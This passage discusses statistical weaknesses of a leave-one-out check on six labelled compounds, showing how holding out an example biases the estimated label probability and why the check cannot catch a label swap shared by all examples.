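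Holding out an example also biases the check. Suppose three of the compounds are active and three inactive. Removing an active one leaves two active and three inactive. A reasoner that starts from a flat prior and learns only how common each label is would then give the true label a probability of 3/7 instead of 1/2. Over six compounds, that makes the examples look worse by a factor of 2.5, which is more than the difference in the table.

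The check also cannot detect a fault that all the examples share. If someone swapped the labels of all six compounds, any five would still predict the sixth's swapped label well, so the check would favour the examples.
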